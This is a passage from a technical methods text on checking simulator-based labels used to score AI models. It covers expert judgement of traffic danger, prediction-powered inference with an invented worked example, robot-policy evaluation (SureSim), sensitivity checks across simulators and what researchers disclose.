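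Personal experience is also a weak guide to rare events, and crash records are far more informative. By the same arithmetic as before, an engineer who has watched 10,000 crossings without seeing a crash can rule out only crash rates above about 3 in 10,000. At a junction with 20,000 crossings a day, that rate would mean six crashes a day.

Experts may also share the simulator's assumptions, particularly if they learned the same safety measures that its designers used. In older experiments with filmed near misses, traffic experts were no more reliable than untrained people, and both groups seemed to judge by the same idea of danger. In a doctoral thesis, Yastremska Kravchenko found that people's perception of danger in recorded traffic depends most on how close the road users come to each other and how serious a collision would be.

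An expert who judges danger by closeness may repeat the program's errors, because time to collision also measures closeness. For example, both may overlook a distracted driver when the gap looks comfortable. Experts can improve on the program by considering severity. The program gives two encounters with a time to collision of 2 seconds the same label at 20 km/h and at 80 km/h, although a car has 16 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed.

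Familiarity can make people less sensitive to a hazard. *Risk perception* asked 800 people from several parts of the world to press a key when a traffic situation felt risky. Participants from India saw little risk in some hazards that worried people elsewhere, such as a stationary car on a highway. A panel of experts from one country could therefore agree with each other and still judge risk by an unusual standard.

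### What experts can see that a simulation can't

Familiarity also has advantages. In the same study, participants from Venezuela were better than others at spotting inconspicuous roadworks in a Venezuelan city. An expert who knows a type of junction may also notice that a simulator leaves something out, which no number of runs would reveal. For example, the model of the Coimbra roundabout discussed earlier lacked a pedestrian crossing that sometimes caused queues. Someone who drove through the roundabout every day might have mentioned the crossing.

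To find omissions like this, researchers should ask experts what the description or the program leaves out that could change the answer. For the junction study, experts might mention pedestrians, drivers who brake before turning, and a parked van that blocks the view.

When an expert points out that the program omits something, the researcher can test whether the omission matters. For example, the researcher could add braking before turns, recompute the labels and count how many change. If many do, that one expert's objection has exposed a serious fault in the label rule, even if ten other experts had approved it.

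## Correcting a simulator-based score with a small independent sample

Researchers can use a random sample of cases with expert labels or field outcomes to estimate how many simulator labels are wrong and to correct the model's score, with a method called prediction-powered inference. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the method for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions but few real measurements. For a simple average, it gives the same estimate as the difference estimator, an older tool from survey statistics. The method doesn't require the predictions to be accurate, so a simulator can supply them.

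### The formula

Give the model a simulator mark for each case: 1 if its judgement matches the simulator label and 0 if not. Researchers collect these marks for a large number of cases, *N*. For a small random sample of *n* cases from the same source, they also obtain an independent mark, based on a field outcome or a blind expert label. Then

corrected score = average simulator mark (*N* cases) + average of (independent mark − simulator mark) (*n* cases)

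The first term is the ordinary agreement score. It is precise because *N* is large, but errors in the simulator labels can make it too high or too low. The second term estimates how far off it is, which is *r* − *m* in the earlier notation, where *A* = *a* − *r* + *m*.

The 95% interval around the corrected score is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ *n* + variance of the simulator marks ÷ *N*)

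### A worked example

In an invented example, a model agrees with the simulator on 83% of 2,000 yes-or-no scenes. The researchers draw another 200 scenes in the same way and get both a simulator label and an independent label for each.

| | Independent label: model right | Independent label: model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator label: model right | 146 | 20 |
| Simulator label: model wrong | 8 | 26 |

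The average difference is (8 − 20) ÷ 200, or −6 points, so the corrected score is 77%. With a variance of 0.136 for the differences and 0.141 for the simulator marks, the formula gives an interval of ±5.4 points, or about 72% to 82%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulator labels alone | 83% | ±1.6 points |
| 200 independent labels alone | 77% | ±5.8 points |
| Both, with the formula above | 77% | ±5.4 points |
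| Both, with a tuned weight | 77% | ±4.9 points |
| Both, with the Rogan-Gladen correction | 77% | ±8.9 points |

The simulator labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value and doesn't include 77%. Nearly all of the correction comes from the independent labels, and adding the 2,000 simulator labels narrows their interval by less than half a point.

The simulator adds so little because it disagrees with the independent labels on 28 of the 200 scenes. The variance of the differences (0.136) is therefore almost as large as that of the independent marks (0.177). More simulated scenes would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave an interval of ±5.1 points.

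A better simulator would narrow the interval much more. If the two labels disagreed on only 4 of the 200 scenes, 3 in one direction and 1 in the other, the corrected score would be 82%, with an interval of about ±2.6 points. The independent labels alone would give ±5.3 points, and researchers would need almost 900 of them to match the combined interval. The interval formula is only a rough approximation, though, when there are so few disagreements.

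The tuned weight comes from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. The basic method can give a wider interval than the independent labels alone if the simulator is poor. Their version multiplies the simulator's contribution by a weight, λ:

corrected score = average independent mark (*n* cases) + λ × (average simulator mark on *N* cases − average simulator mark on *n* cases)

A weight of 1 gives the basic formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the simulator out. The method estimates the best weight from the data, and in this example it is about 0.59. With reasonably large samples, the result is essentially never worse than using the independent labels alone.

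The Rogan-Gladen correction discussed earlier uses the same data to estimate the simulator's sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this correction always has higher variance than prediction-powered inference. Here its interval is even wider than the one from the independent labels alone, partly because specificity is estimated from only the 46 scenes where the model was wrong.

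### SureSim: real and simulated robot trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to robots. Its method, SureSim, estimates a robot policy's average performance across many objects and starting positions. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A robot arm tried to pick up the objects and put them on a plate or in a box, both in reality and in simulation. Each attempt received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

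SureSim assumes that the test situations are independent random draws from the range of situations the researchers care about. The researchers choose at random which situations to run on the real robot and pair each real trial with a simulation of the same situation. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials, whereas the formula above relies on a large-sample approximation.

The table shows three tests, each with 60 paired results. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The second, π0, is a general-purpose policy that the researchers fine-tuned on seven objects.

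| Policy | Correlation, real and simulated | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken about 82 trials instead of 60. The variances suggest that a saving of more than 40% was possible. SureSim probably saved less because intervals that hold for any sample size have to be wider.

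In the third test, the simulator didn't help, although its average score was close to the real one (0.93 compared with 0.98). The robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict the few trials in which the robot did worse. The differences between the simulated and real scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so adding them to the estimate could only make it less precise. The researchers had used the same policy and simulator in the second test, but with a fourth, harder starting position. A simulator that helps on one set of cases can therefore be useless on a subset of them.

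The gap between average simulated and real scores doesn't show whether a simulator will help. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a test in which robot programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. If each real trial had a simulated counterpart, the outcomes could have differed in as few as 10 pairs or as many as 26. The simulator would reduce the uncertainty if 10 pairs differed, but the basic formula would increase it if 26 did. Readers can't tell which case applies unless researchers publish the paired results.

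### Applying the method to language models

The same formula applies to robots and language models because it requires only an easily obtained mark for every case and a trusted mark for a random sample. The marks can score a robot's grasp or a model's answer about two cars.

Researchers already use prediction-powered inference to evaluate language models, typically with another model supplying the predicted labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses it to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's response to another's, with GPT-5.2 predicting their preferences. GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in only 68% of comparisons, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict when it would agree with the human.

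Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how many trusted labels such methods can save. Their theory covers any source of right-or-wrong marks, including a simulator. They proved that if the source is no more accurate than the model it marks, no unbiased correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. In their experiments with model judges, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

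In the worked example, the simulator is right on 172 of the 200 scenes (86%) and the model on 77%, so this limit doesn't apply. Even so, the tuned weight saves only 30% of the independent labels, making the 200 worth about 286. As language models improve, they may become more accurate than some simulators on questions about real traffic, and the limit will then apply.

The independent labels remain useful when a new model comes out because they describe the scenes, not the model. To replace the old correction of −6 points, the researchers only have to collect the new model's answers and recalculate the average difference.

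### When the correction is valid

The small sample has to be random. If experts label only clear-cut scenes, they will find few simulator errors and the correction will be too small. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, point out that using only the trusted labels doesn't solve this, because the same selection biases them too. Answers of "can't tell" also leave gaps. If experts give that answer for 10 of the 200 scenes, the researchers can count the model as wrong on all 10 and then as right on all 10, which gives a range of 5 points.

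Researchers can check some types of scene more often than others, as long as they know each scene's chance of selection. Suppose the simulator labels 100 scenes "dangerous" and 1,900 "safe", and experts check all of the first group and a random 190 of the second. Each difference between the simulator's label and the experts' in the "safe" group must then count ten times as much as one in the "dangerous" group. If the researchers choose new scenes in response to earlier results, they need a version of the method designed for that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling plan.

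Both samples also have to come from the same population. SureSim's experiments met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulations used objects from a separate online collection. In the second test, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the objects also used in real trials and 0.77 on the extra ones. The formula would estimate its real performance at about 0.78, but it averaged 0.825 in the real trials. The gap may be partly due to chance, but the extra objects may also have been harder. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a safer procedure for a similar robot test, in which all the situations are drawn first and a random subset is then run for real.

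Researchers shouldn't also use the small sample to improve the simulator. Suppose they try several cut-offs for a traffic conflict and keep the one that best matches the experts on the 200 scenes. The simulator will then look more accurate on those scenes than it is elsewhere, and the interval will be too narrow. Song and colleagues found this effect in housing data when they trained a prediction model on the same data they used for the correction. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the cut-off on other scenes.

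Finally, the independent label has to be closer to the truth than the simulator label. The formula estimates the score the model would get if experts had labelled every case, and by the bound derived earlier, that score can differ from true accuracy by as much as the experts' error rate. If the experts, like the simulator, assume that drivers hold a constant speed, the correction will leave that error in place. For arrival times, which a program calculates better than people do, the correction could make the score less accurate.

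### Checks without independent labels

Without any field outcomes or expert labels, researchers can't estimate the correction, but they can find out which labels depend on doubtful assumptions, for example by varying the uncertain parameters. In the earlier friction example, the sliding block stops after 0.51 or 0.68 metres, depending on the coefficient. The choice of coefficient therefore changes the answer to "does it pass a line 0.6 metres away?" but not the answer for a line 1 metre away.

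The researchers should vary the parameters together, because two small changes can alter a label that neither would alter alone. Testing every combination becomes impractical, since ten parameters with three values each have 59,049 combinations. A few hundred random combinations per case will find most unstable labels, though they can miss those that change only in rare combinations.

Researchers can then score the model on the stable cases alone. Suppose 1,600 of 2,000 labels are stable, and the model agrees with 1,440 of these and with 220 of the other 400. It scores 83% on all cases but 90% on the stable ones. The 90% figure is misleading unless the researchers also report that they dropped 20% of the cases. Those were probably the closest calls, where judgement matters most. If every stable label is correct, the model's true accuracy on all 2,000 cases could be anywhere from 72% to 92%,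 depending on how many of the dropped cases it got right.

Another check is to run the same cases in a second simulator. If the two give different answers to the same fully specified question, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, tested robot policies in two simulators on tasks such as threading a rope through a clip. They needed real trials to find that success rates in their own simulator, built from videos and scans of the real objects, tracked real success rates much more closely than those in IsaacLab, an established simulator.

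Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may share an assumption, such as that drivers can always stop in time. Suppose each of three simulators is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in 0.1% of cases. But if a shared assumption causes four-fifths of each simulator's errors, all three are wrong in at least 8% of cases.

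Varying the parameters has the same weakness, since it tests only what the researchers thought to vary. Badithela and colleagues also compared two versions of their simulator with different lighting, using π0 and the same four starting positions as in the second test. Results from the two versions had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.59 between simulation and reality. Someone who saw only the 0.97 might conclude that the simulator matched reality almost perfectly.

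A few real trials can make variations of a simulator more useful. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) runs a bank of simulators with randomly varied parameters and gives more weight to those that predict real trials well. Their predictions then determine how much each new real trial counts towards the estimated average. Weighting the trials this way can bias the estimate, so it helps only if the gain in precision outweighs the bias.

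### What to disclose

Readers can't repeat any of these checks unless researchers describe how they produced the labels. Seemingly minor settings can matter. Badithela and colleagues, for example, report that they adjusted the simulated lighting until the robot performed as well as possible. Their paired trials correct for this adjustment's effect on the average score, but a study that used only simulation would have no such correction.

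| What to disclose | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Name, version, timestep, random seeds, every setting changed from its default and how the researchers chose it |
| Label rule | The exact formula and cut-offs, preferably as code, and the share of cases with each label |
| Exclusions | The number of cases dropped at each stage, the reason, and whether it happened before or after the model answered |
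| Prompt | The full text for several cases, including any distances, times to collision or warnings that a program calculated |
| Training exposure | Whether the model trained on this simulator, its labels or the published test cases |
| Independent labels | How the researchers chose the sample, who or what supplied the labels, and the four counts that compare them with the simulator labels |

Researchers often cannot establish a commercial model's training exposure, because its developer may not publish the training data. They should then describe it as unknown. They can also generate new scenes after the model's release, but the model may still have learned the label rule from older scenes or from the simulator's documentation.
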